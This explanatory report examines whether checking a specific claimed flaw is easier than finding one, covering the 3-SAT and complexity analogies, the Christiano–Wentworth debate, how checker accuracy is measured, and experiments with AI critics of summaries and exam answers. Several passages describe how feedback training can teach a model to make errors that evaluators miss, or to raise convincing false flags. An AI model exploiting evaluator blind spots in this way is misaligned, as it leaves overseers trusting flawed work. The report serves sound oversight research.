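# Finding flaws versus checking claimed flaws: the evidence

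## Finding a flaw and checking a claimed flaw

A person supervising an AI system may have to find flaws in a program, proof, summary or factual statement it produced. Sometimes another person or a model has already pointed to a specific error, and the supervisor only has to decide whether that claim is right. Many plans for supervising advanced AI assume that checking such a claim is easier than finding the error, and that people will still be able to check claims when the work is too long or difficult for them to search unaided.

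A short Python function shows the difference. A teacher uses it to average exam scores, entering -1 for each student who missed the exam. Line 2 leaves those students out.

```
1  def class_average(scores):
2      present = [s for s in scores if s >= 0]
3      total = sum(present)
4      return total / len(present)
```

A reviewer checking whether the function has a bug must first decide what to try, and has no way of knowing when to stop. The reviewer might check whether line 2 drops a score of 0 along with the absences (it does not), whether half marks cause problems, or whether the function fails when the list includes a student's name by mistake.

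Suppose instead that a colleague says the input [-1, -1] makes line 4 fail. The reviewer only has to follow two numbers through the function. Line 2 drops both and leaves an empty list, line 3 makes the total 0, and line 4 divides 0 by 0, so Python halts with an error. The reviewer has confirmed the flaw without having to think of a class in which everybody missed the exam.

The colleague's remark is a *flag*, a claim that an answer contains a particular flaw. The *critic* is the person or model that raises a flag, and the *checker* is the one that decides whether it is true. A flag is true if the flaw exists and matters, and false otherwise. The list [-1, -1] is a *witness*, a concrete item that the checker can inspect to settle whether a flag is true.

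### Why checking should be easier

A claimed flaw tells the checker where to look, which saves little work in four lines of code but most of the work in a large code base. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about training models with human feedback, Jan Leike describes a critic who names an input and the line at which the code departs from what the programmer intended. The reviewer then only has to go to that line and check whether the code does so on that input.

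A correct claim of a flaw can also come with a witness, a single item that proves the flaw is there. The critic has then already done the search, which takes the most work. Not every correct claim has a witness. For example, "This summary leaves out the main point" may be correct, but no single item settles which point is the main one.

The checker of a true flag also has a logical advantage, because one example is enough to prove that a flaw exists. Proving that there is no flaw requires covering every case, and the function above accepts infinitely many lists. A false flag can therefore be harder to reject than a true one is to accept, since the checker may have to rule out every case in which the flaw could appear.

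### An unsatisfied clause

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write flags, which they call critiques. Alongside their main experiments, in which such flags helped people find flaws in summaries, they used small artificial tasks where a program could decide whether a flag was true. One of these was 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in logic. The solver receives a formula and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause contains three conditions joined by "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true. Here is a small formula of this kind:

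(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or d) and (a or c or not d)

Suppose a solver proposes a = false, b = true, c = true, d = false. A critic replies that the third clause fails. The checker looks up three values and finds that "not b", "not c" and d are all false. The clause therefore fails, and one failed clause makes the whole proposal wrong.

As the formula grows, solving the puzzle becomes much harder than checking a proposed solution or a claimed flaw. With 50 variables there are 2^50 possible settings, about a million billion. Good solvers skip most of them, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Judging a proposed setting against 200 clauses takes at most 600 lookups, and checking a claimed flaw in one clause takes three. Most of the reduction in work therefore comes from judging a proposed solution instead of solving the puzzle. Finding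 a flaw in a wrong proposal is also easy here, because a critic can go through the list of clauses, but a reviewer of real code has no such list. Saunders and colleagues also chose their artificial tasks so that claimed flaws would be easier to evaluate than answers, which means the tasks illustrate that assumption but aren't evidence for it.

### What complexity theory contributes

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

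Saunders and colleagues build an analogy on this, treating the human supervisor as a computer limited to quick calculations and the model as a computer without limits. If people train a model by demonstrating solutions, it learns only what people can solve, which corresponds to P. If people judge the model's solutions, supervision extends to NP. If people judge only flags, it extends one level further, to problems of the form "is there an answer with no valid flag against it?" Flags against flags add another level, and so on.

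The analogy shows that a judge of limited ability could in principle supervise work that the judge can neither produce nor assess directly, provided that the critic finds every flaw and the judge decides correctly on every claimed flaw. Experiments are needed to find out how far real critics and real people meet those two conditions. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a calculation needs grows in the worst case. They don't describe how long a human reviewer takes to check a page of code, or how often that reviewer is wrong.

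NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If NP is larger than P, some of these problems are hard to solve, but this doesn't show that solutions to a given real-world task are easy to check, and for many tasks they are not. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

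### Two gaps under one slogan

The slogan "verification is easier than generation" covers two comparisons. One sets solving a problem against judging a finished solution. The other sets finding a flaw against judging a flag. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on all four tasks:

| Task | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | A question | An answer |
| Judging | A question and an answer | A verdict on whether the answer has flaws |
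| Finding | A question and an answer | A flag |
| Checking | A question, an answer and a flag | A verdict on the flag |

The two gaps can differ widely within one task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of 505,579 + 900,050 with the wrong answer 1,505,629. Judging that answer takes almost as much work as solving the problem, because a person more or less has to add the numbers again. But if a critic says that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, the checker only has to add 5 and 9 and see that the two zeros in the ten-thousands column carry nothing over.

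Much of the published evidence concerns solving and judging. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models both solve problems from 12 benchmarks and judge one another's complete solutions as correct or incorrect. Judges caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. Better solvers were generally better judges, although this relation weakened on easy problems. The tests did not measure how well models check claimed flaws, because no critic pointed out a specific error for the judges to assess. A judge that overlooks an error in a fluent solution may still recognise it once someone identifies the line.

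The same care applies to results that suggest checking is harder. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done by directing AI agents, argues that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's reasoning. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that studies of language models repeatedly find verification easier, but it also cites a contrary result from software testing, in which models were better at writing test oracles (statements of what a program ought to output) than at telling which existing oracles were correct. Both results concern judging a whole piece of work, not checking a specific claimed flaw. If a critic supplies an input that crashes the 200-line script, the reviewer can confirm the crash without reconstructing much of the author's reasoning.

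Some engineers already design around the distinction. In the agent system that *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes, a verifying agent normally receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement that applies, rather than working through the whole problem again. The paper's reason is that a verifier of similar ability, told to redo everything, can make a fresh chain of errors.

### Human judgement in training

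The question matters for AI because developers train models on human judgements. People usually rate or compare a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. According to Saunders and colleagues, this creates an incentive to give answers in which people find no flaws. Such answers may have no flaws, or they may have flaws that people overlook. If evaluators consistently miss some type of error, training can teach a model to make it.

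Leike expects this to get worse as models improve, because they take on harder tasks while people's ability to evaluate the work reliably does not improve with them. His example is a model that writes an entire code base with many subtle bugs. The proposed remedy is a second model, a critic, that points out possible bugs to the human evaluator. People must train the critic too, by judging whether the bugs it flags are real, and the critic helps only if judging those flags is easier than judging the code.

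That condition can fail. Demonstrating a bug may take a complicated test case, which then needs checking itself, perhaps with the help of another critic. Saunders and colleagues give another example. Asking how to solve climate change leads to hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so no step is simpler to evaluate than the one before.

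### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth have long disagreed about whether verification is, in general, easier than generation. Christiano helped develop training on human preferences, and Wentworth is a researcher in alignment, the study of how to make AI act as people intend. They argued about the question in 2022 in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an essay in which Leike proposed building AI systems that would do alignment research.

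Wentworth's objection starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Selecting research proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Wentworth supports this by arguing that, among all possible ten-page documents, there should be exponentially fewer that both look good and are good than that merely look good, because being good is an additional complicated condition.

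Christiano answered that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, even where nobody has stated the problem formally. The difference is small in fields that rest on complicated judgements, and he thought alignment research fell somewhere in between. He also thought the count proved too much, since it would apply equally to proposals by human authors. Wentworth replied that human authors can inspect their own thinking, not just the finished text. Christiano conceded that fooling a reviewer is easier when the review is short. With a long review and well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expected that doing honest good work would quite quickly become easier than fooling the reviewer.

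Christiano also held that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than devising one. Another participant brought up AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that learning which attacks to worry about had taken roughly ten times the effort of designing the cipher, while its security remained unproven. The two points are compatible, because the history of AES shows how hard it is to establish that no attack exists, whereas Christiano was talking about recognising a single attack that somebody has already described. A checker with a flag has the same task.

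Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that close research into almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would reveal defects he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers who do not know what to look for cannot reward a maker for getting it right, and he expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem. Several commenters objected that Christiano claims verification is *easier* than generation, which can be true even if verification is hard. A chair with a hidden defect is still easier to assess than to build. Wentworth replied that a single property people cannot verify is enough to block delegation if safety depends on it.

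His household examples apply mainly to judging without help. He describes getting a sore neck at a desk and working out only later that the screen had kept his head at an awkward angle. He could have checked this by sitting down if somebody had pointed it out, but nobody did. The argument from Goodhart's law is a more serious problem for checkers, because developers can train a critic on human approval just as they train any other model, and the flaws it claims may then look real whether or not they are.

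In the same 2022 discussion, Leike doubted that people on their own could reject every bad proposal, but he was more optimistic about people working with AI critics. He also thought that wrongly accepting a proposal is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, because more computing power can make up for rejected good proposals.

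## How the difference is measured

Suppose reviewers working alone find 40% of the bugs in a set of programs and accept 90% of a critic's correct bug reports. These invented figures do not show that checking is more than twice as easy as finding, because the 40% is a share of all the bugs, while the 90% is a share of only those the critic reported, which may be the obvious ones. The 90% also excludes the critic's incorrect reports, so reviewers who accepted every report without reading it would score 100%.

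Comparing finding with checking takes at least three numbers. The first is the *finding rate*, the share of *reference flaws* that someone discovers without seeing any flags (claimed flaws). Reference flaws are those the experimenters planted or established beforehand. The other two numbers measure checking accuracy: s is the share of true flags that the checker accepts, and f is the share of false flags that the checker accepts. A good checker has a high s and a low f. Someone who accepts flags at random has s equal to f, whether both are 10% or 90%.

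A reviewer should be credited with finding a flaw only if they identify it, because a person or model can reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on 114 pairs of hardware designs, each with a correct and a faulty version of the same circuit. The models saw one design at a time. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%, so counting rejections as discoveries would nearly double its finding rate.

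### How many accepted flags are true

Whoever acts on a checker's verdicts needs to know what share of the accepted flags are true, which is their *precision*. Let π be the share of all flags that are true. Then πs of all flags are true and accepted, (1 − π)f are false and accepted, and

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In an invented example, a critic raises 100 flags, of which 60 are true. The checker accepts 90% of true flags (s) and 30% of false ones (f), so it accepts 54 true flags and 12 false ones. Precision, the share of accepted flags that are true, is 54/66, or 82%. If only 5 of the 100 flags were true, the same checker would accept on average 4.5 true flags and 28.5 false ones, and precision would fall to about 14%.

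The checker is equally careful in both cases. Checking multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by s/f, the rate at which the checker accepts true flags divided by the rate at which it accepts false ones. Here s/f is 3, so a ratio of 5 to 95 becomes 15 to 95, and most of the accepted flags are still false. Even a fairly good checker can therefore accept mostly false flags if the critic raises many of them.

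The formula treats s and f as fixed, but people's rates change with the share of true cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. When cancerous cells were rarest, majority votes by groups of seven missed even more of them than individuals did, because most individuals were already wrong. If checkers of flags behave the same way, rates from a test with equal numbers of true and false flags will not apply when true flags are rare.

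*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated both rates for people taking advice from AI, using ten datasets on medical diagnosis, fake videos and other judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% if it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so the formula gives a precision of 73%. That is somewhat better than accepting everything, but people turned down two-thirds of the correct advice. In most of these tasks the advice was a verdict, such as a diagnosis, which gave people less to check than a specific claimed flaw would have.

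### Where reference flaws come from

The simplest way to get a reference flaw is to damage correct work, so the experimenters know exactly what is wrong and where. But mechanical damage tends to be easy to spot. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both a real fault made by a language model and a planted one. The tested models missed the real faults 28 times out of 504 and the planted ones 9 times out of 504. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault, such as a swapped operator, changes a single visible symbol, whereas a real one is part of code that a model generated to look right.

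The difference was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of a system that screens AI answers to database questions. Where the screening relied on an AI judge, the system withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. Even the 70–90% figure overstates how well the system detects errors, because it also withheld at least a third of the answers with no planted errors.

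Planted flaws can also be unusually hard. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted bugs that an AI critic had at least sometimes missed, and people found these harder to catch than natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could tell its planted bugs from natural ones. The bias thus depends on who or what plants the flaws and with what instructions.

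Damaged work may also contain flaws that nobody planted, which makes false positives hard to count. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, scored AI reviewers against 150 planted errors in 30 programs and documents, so a correct report of any other defect counted as a false positive. Such cases can be common. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people examined 25 flags that had counted as false because the answer avoided the error the experimenters had tried to induce. They found that 22 pointed to other real errors and none was clearly a false alarm. For the same reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports how many of the reference flaws the reviewers found but not their precision, the share of their reports that were correct.

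Some experimenters ask people to write deliberately misleading answers and record the intended flaw, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries. Because the writer is trying to fool them, readers will usually find these flaws less often than honest mistakes, and a critic's help may look more valuable than it would in ordinary work. This may be the right test for supervising a model that deceives people, if the model's tricks resemble the human writers'.

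Other studies use natural flaws that people have already caught, for instance in old code reviews. Their selection favours human finders, since every flaw on the list is one that a person found. Such a list can also leave out many flaws. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 391 issues from human reviews of 200 code changes, then had six AI models propose more and 80 engineers verify the proposals. The final list has 1,505 issues. A reviewer who found all 1,114 added issues and nothing else would have scored zero against the original list. The longer list has its own bias, since the five models the researchers later tested were all among the six that had proposed additions.

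*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) converts human review comments into tests that a program passes or fails. These tests show more reliably whether a flaw is real, but they cover only the flaws that human reviewers raised.

### FindTheFlaws and expert annotation

Experts can also go through finished answers and mark what is wrong with them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long answers with expert annotations, so that researchers could test whether a judge who rejects an answer has identified the real problem. The flaws themselves come from several sources:

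| Dataset | Material | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own errors, on questions chosen because it did badly |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 198 graduate-level science questions | Misleading solutions that a model drafted and experts usually revised |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | Errors that a model inserted and the researchers checked |
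| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs that a model inserted and test cases confirmed |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Errors in model-written arguments, half of them for the wrong answer |

The tested models first judged whether a solution was correct and then, if it was flawed, had to name the same error as the expert. Some models did much better at the first task than at the second. GPT-4o, for example, judged the science solutions about as well as other leading models of its time but was worse at naming the errors.

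One version of Python650 is close to a test of checking flags. The judge receives a program and an argument that the program is right or wrong, and decides whether that verdict is correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in the extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that human programmers accepted 93% of the arguments with the correct verdict and 8% of those with the wrong one. These rates are not quite s and f, because some arguments defend a program instead of claiming a bug.

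An argument can also reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments whose verdict was correct, and the researchers left these out of the main test. In a separate test of such arguments, a human programmer named the same problem as the reference annotator only 26% of the time. An argument may be right that a program contains a bug but wrong about what the bug is. Under this report's definition that is a false flag, but a test that scores only the verdict will count it as true.

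Expert annotations can be wrong. On the medical questions, the clinicians' own answers matched the official key between 51% and 59% of the time, although they could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers excluded the 97 of 319 cases in which neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. CELS excludes the sentences on which reviewers disagreed, about 18% of the total. These exclusions make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but they also remove cases that a checker in real use would have to decide, so scores are likely to be too high.

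Experts can disagree much more when they are judging flags. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers decided whether reported mismatches between software and its documentation were genuine. On 18 reports, their agreement was 61%, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed partly because they had different views on which behaviour the documentation should preserve. In such cases, more time or expertise may not produce a single correct label.

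### What accuracy and F1 conceal

Researchers often summarize the results as accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, or as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low. For a checker, recall is s.

The table compares the checker from the invented example with a stricter checker, who accepts 70% of true flags and 10% of false ones, and with two people who do not check.

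| Checker | Accuracy, 60 of 100 true | Precision, 60 of 100 true | Accuracy, 5 of 100 true | Precision, 5 of 100 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (s = 90%, f = 30%) | 82% | 82% | 71% | 14% |
| Strict (s = 70%, f = 10%) | 78% | 91% | 89% | 27% |
| Accepts every flag | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Rejects every flag | 40% | No accepted flags | 95% | No accepted flags |

The lenient checker is more accurate than the strict one when most flags are true, and less accurate when few are. When few are true, rejecting every flag is more accurate than either checker. F1 penalises rejecting every flag but gives a high score to accepting every flag. When most flags are true, accepting them all scores 0.75, against 0.79 for the strict checker.

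The two real checkers are equally good at telling true flags from false ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, uses signal detection theory to separate this ability, called sensitivity, from a general readiness to reject work. Sensitivity is d′ = z(s) − z(f), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both checkers have a d′ of about 1.8 and differ only in how much evidence they require before accepting a flag. Which one is better depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm.

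Published results show that critics with similar accuracy or F1 can make different errors. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 70% and Llama 3.3 70B had 66%. GPT-4.1 passed only 2% of the faulty designs but rejected 59% of the correct ones, while Llama passed 26% of the faulty designs and rejected 41% of the correct ones. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.7 both had an F1 of about 16%. Claude, working as an agent, found 10% of the known issues with a precision of 40%, while GLM, working without extra context, found 28% with a precision of 11%.

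In the extended *FindTheFlaws*, a clinician judged 222 medical answers, 160 of them flawed, with an accuracy of 58% and an F1 of 0.55. The clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones, a difference that neither score shows. Calling every answer flawed would have given an accuracy of 72%. The F1 of 0.55 treats correct answers as the positive class. If flawed answers are the positive class instead, the same verdicts give an F1 of 0.60.

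### What a fair test needs

Experiments with AI critics often report that people list more flaws when they have help. Suppose an editor working alone reports four flaws, three of them real. The editor then sees eight flags, three of which describe real flaws the editor had missed, and accepts all eight without checking them. The editor has now reported 12 flaws, six of them real. The number of real flaws has doubled, but precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, has fallen from 75% to 50%. To show that people check well, an experiment must also record which false flags they reject.

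A fair test gives checkers both true and false flags, ideally in the proportion they would meet in practice. It also has people review the same answers without flags, to measure how often they find the flaws themselves. The same people can do both tasks on different answers, or the experimenters can randomly assign people to two groups. If specialists check flags while novices search for flaws, the result may only measure the difference in expertise.

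Searchers and checkers should have equal time, including the time checkers spend reading flags. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit, though people took about as long with help as without. A limit matters most for the claim that checking saves work, because a searcher with unlimited time may eventually find everything the critic found.

Something other than the checker must establish which flags are true. If a flag counts as true because the checker accepted it, precision is 100% by definition. A failing test case or a record of the planted flaw can confirm that a flag is true, but the record cannot show that a flag about something else is false.

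The checkers should also do better than people who just trust the critic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues make this point about methods for supervising AI in general in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a model answered exam questions better than people alone or the model alone. Part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest, which takes no skill in judging the model's arguments.

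## Experiments with summaries and exam questions

An early experiment by Saunders and colleagues meets some of these requirements. People reviewed the same summaries with and without flags from a model, and some of the summaries contained a flaw that the researchers knew about in advance.

### Summaries with and without flags

Each summary answered a question about a longer text, such as what happened to a character called Yafa in the winter of 1990. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. The reviewers were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. They had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could while reading only as much of the text as they needed.

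For each question, a model wrote one summary and a contractor wrote two, one honest and one misleading. Six reviewers took part, so each summary had one reviewer with help and one without. Those with help saw up to eight flags, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. Clicking a flag copied it into the reviewer's list. Reviewers could then edit the text, but they edited only 15% of the flags they copied.

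Reviewers with help reported about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers without help, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6. Reports of minor flaws and omissions rose the most, but reports of serious flaws and false statements also rose.

Reviewers who copied false flags would also raise these counts, so the misleading summaries offer a stricter test. Their writers were told to include a severe error that readers would take a long time to notice. With help, reviewers found this error in 45% of the misleading summaries, compared with 27% without help. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

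One of these summaries described the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. In the honest version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police and its own staff. The misleading version replaced the police with judges. The reviewer without help complained about two omissions and missed the change. The reviewer with help accepted a flag stating that the ministry was not responsible for preventing offences by judges and ministry staff. The flag identified the right sentence, but if the honest summary is accurate, the flag was wrong about the staff, because the ministry is responsible for preventing their offences.

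The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the flaws that reviewers reported. They considered 73% valid without help and 71% with it, while the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. By these figures, reviewers reported about 0.85 flaws per summary without help and 1.35 with it, and roughly two-thirds of the additional reports were valid. Help therefore led reviewers to report more real flaws at almost the same precision, but it also raised the number of invalid reports from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39.

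### The missing acceptance rates

The experiment does not show how accurately people checked the flags. Nobody judged the flags that reviewers saw but didn't use, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the true flags or what share of the false flags they accepted. Reviewers used about one flag per summary, so they did not accept everything. But they may have passed over a flag because it was false, because it repeated another, or because it was true and they failed to confirm it. Repetition was common. Four of the model's eight flags on a summary about the family of Noël Oakeshott were for leaving out the children's names.

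The 45% is ambiguous for the same reason. When reviewers with help missed the intended flaw, either the model had not flagged it or the reviewer had rejected the flag. A better critic would help only in the first case. Saunders and colleagues published the flags that reviewers saw and the ones they used, so other researchers could label the unused flags and calculate the missing rates.

Those labels would be less certain than labels for a program that either crashes or doesn't. In one sample, the model raised three flags with nearly the same point, that a summary of a story should mention the "Transitioners", and a labeller marked one helpful and the other two unhelpful. When labellers had to choose the more helpful of two flags, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they chose the better of two summaries. Choosing between two flags is different from deciding whether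 one is true, but one would expect more agreement about flags if they were much easier to judge than summaries.

The 73% for reviewers without help is not typical of everyone who looks for errors in summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers compared short highlights with the longer descriptions they came from and marked the errors. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and the researchers suspect that workers marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in the source.

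### Time, difficulty and an abandoned design

The clearest sign that flags save work comes from an earlier trial by Saunders and colleagues, which varied the number of flags:

| Flags shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary | Minutes per reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.8 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.3 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

These counts include invalid reports, so they overstate the saving if help made people less careful. In another trial, the model supplied quotations to support its flags, and reviewers finished a little under a minute sooner but found no more flaws. Simply highlighting the words that a flag shared with the text saved almost as much time.

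The task left little room for larger savings. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes summarisation as a task that people understand well, with each summary taking about ten minutes to evaluate. The critic was also fairly harmless. It had learned by imitating flags that labellers wrote and was not trained further to win approval, so its false flags were the kind of mistakes people might make themselves.

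Saunders and colleagues first tried a different design, in which people chose the better of two answers and their choices were scored against the combined verdict of five unaided people. Flags written by humans made a single person's choices significantly more accurate. The model's flags improved accuracy only slightly, within the noise, and the researchers dropped the design because detecting an effect took too much labelling. Their main result is therefore about how many flaws people list, and it leaves open whether the model's flags also help people choose between answers.

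### Critiques of critiques

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can score people's judgements without relying on other people's opinions. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions to test whether judging gets easier with each step away from the original problem. In the analogy with complexity classes, each step corresponds to adding a level of flags against other flags.

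Thirty-two graduates took part, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They first answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks, and wrote down their reasoning. At the critique stage, a participant read two of these answers, assessed them, and then chose an answer. At the next stage, a participant read the same two answers and two critiques of them, assessed the critiques, and then chose an answer. Participants had 20 minutes per question at every stage and could not look anything up.

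A critique in this experiment is broader than a flag. The critic can agree with both answers and always ends by giving its own choice.

In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people answering alone to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. It also rose at both steps in the other four tasks. But a critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes five pieces of work. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues spent the same effort on simpler work and took the majority answer. Five pieces of work can be five separate answers, or two answers and three critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

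| Task | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote of answers, equal effort | Vote of critiques, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

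Most of the advantage over critiques disappears in this comparison. In English reading, a critique of critiques scored 60.9% and a vote among critiques scored 60.8%. In Chinese reading the two were equal. One question out of 64 is worth 1.6 points, so mathematics is the only task in which the extra level gained at least two questions. The advantage over a vote among plain answers is larger, between 1.6 and 8.8 points. With so few questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about five points, although the uncertainty in a comparison is probably smaller when both methods answer the same questions.

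Wen and colleagues added a third level of critique for two of the tasks. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.0% and 91.2% for equal-effort votes at the second level. These gains amount to fewer than three questions in English and fewer than two in mathematics.

Participants did more than count votes. In mathematics they scored 90.6%, while following the majority of the earlier answers and critiques scores 81.3%. But the majority rule is a weak baseline because it gives the original answers as much weight as the critiques. Copying one critique at random would score about 82.5% in mathematics, the average for critiques, and would do slightly better than the majority rule in all five tasks. People judging critiques beat random copying by about eight points in mathematics but by only 1.6 points, or one question, on the civil service exam.

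### Final answers and valid critiques

Wen and colleagues conclude that it is easier to critique a critique than to produce one. But scores can also rise because people at later stages see more material, including worked solutions they might not have thought of, and because they choose between two candidates instead of starting from nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that people are better at comparing items than at judging a single one.

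The score also depends only on whether the final answer matches the key. A participant can misjudge both critiques and still solve the problem, or pick the correct option after accepting a bad argument for it. An example in the instructions illustrates this. The question asks which of four options does not illustrate the value of handing down traditional crafts. The answer is B, because B refers to medical pottery while the passage mentions only household pots. Two critics choose B for this reason. The participant judging them finds part of one critic's argument unconvincing but also chooses B, because it is plainly right. The score would be the same whether or not the participant's objection was correct.

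The times also suggest that people judging critiques redid much of the work of answering the questions. In mathematics they spent 15.5 minutes judging critiques and 14.6 minutes answering alone. In English reading the time fell only from 18.4 minutes alone to 15.8 with critiques, while in Chinese reading it fell from 17.8 to 10.3. Confirming a specific error in a calculation should take much less time than solving the problem, but the task also required reading four pieces of reasoning and writing another.

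To find out whether critiques are easier to check than to write, the researchers would have to record whether each objection was correct and whether the next participant judged it correctly, neither of which the answer key can show.

### Judging a model's work

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues had language models write everything except the final judgement. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on harder mathematics questions and on an exam for Chinese students majoring in English. The table shows the participants' accuracy, with the accuracy of the model's work they judged in brackets.

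| Test and model | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

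Unlike in the all-human experiment, accuracy did not improve steadily. In three of the four rows, people did worse when judging critiques of critiques than when judging critiques. The exception is English with the larger model, where accuracy rose from 64.1% to 71.9% after falling at the previous step. If these tests also had 64 questions, as the scores suggest, the changes at the last step range from one question to five, which is too few to show whether a further level helps or hurts.

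Much of the improvement over answering alone comes from reading the work of a model that is better at the test. In English, participants scored 34.4% alone and 67.2% when judging the larger model's answers, but 65.6% of those answers were correct, so copying one at random would have scored nearly as well. People scored higher than the work they were judging in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average gain across all twelve was about four points.

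The choice of questions probably made the task easier. Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Its answers to the remaining questions varied, so the reader could often tell that something was wrong because two answers disagreed. The reader has no such clue when a model makes the same mistake every time, but the researchers had excluded those questions.

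Wen and colleagues also tested models as judges, using the verdicts to train a system that picks the best of several mathematics solutions. When a 7-billion-parameter judge supervised larger models, the results generally improved if those models criticised their own work before the judge gave its verdict, but judging the answers directly worked better when the judge was stronger than the model it supervised. They suggest that a weak model's self-criticism can mislead a stronger judge. Even where the method works, it depends on the supervised model producing useful criticism of itself.

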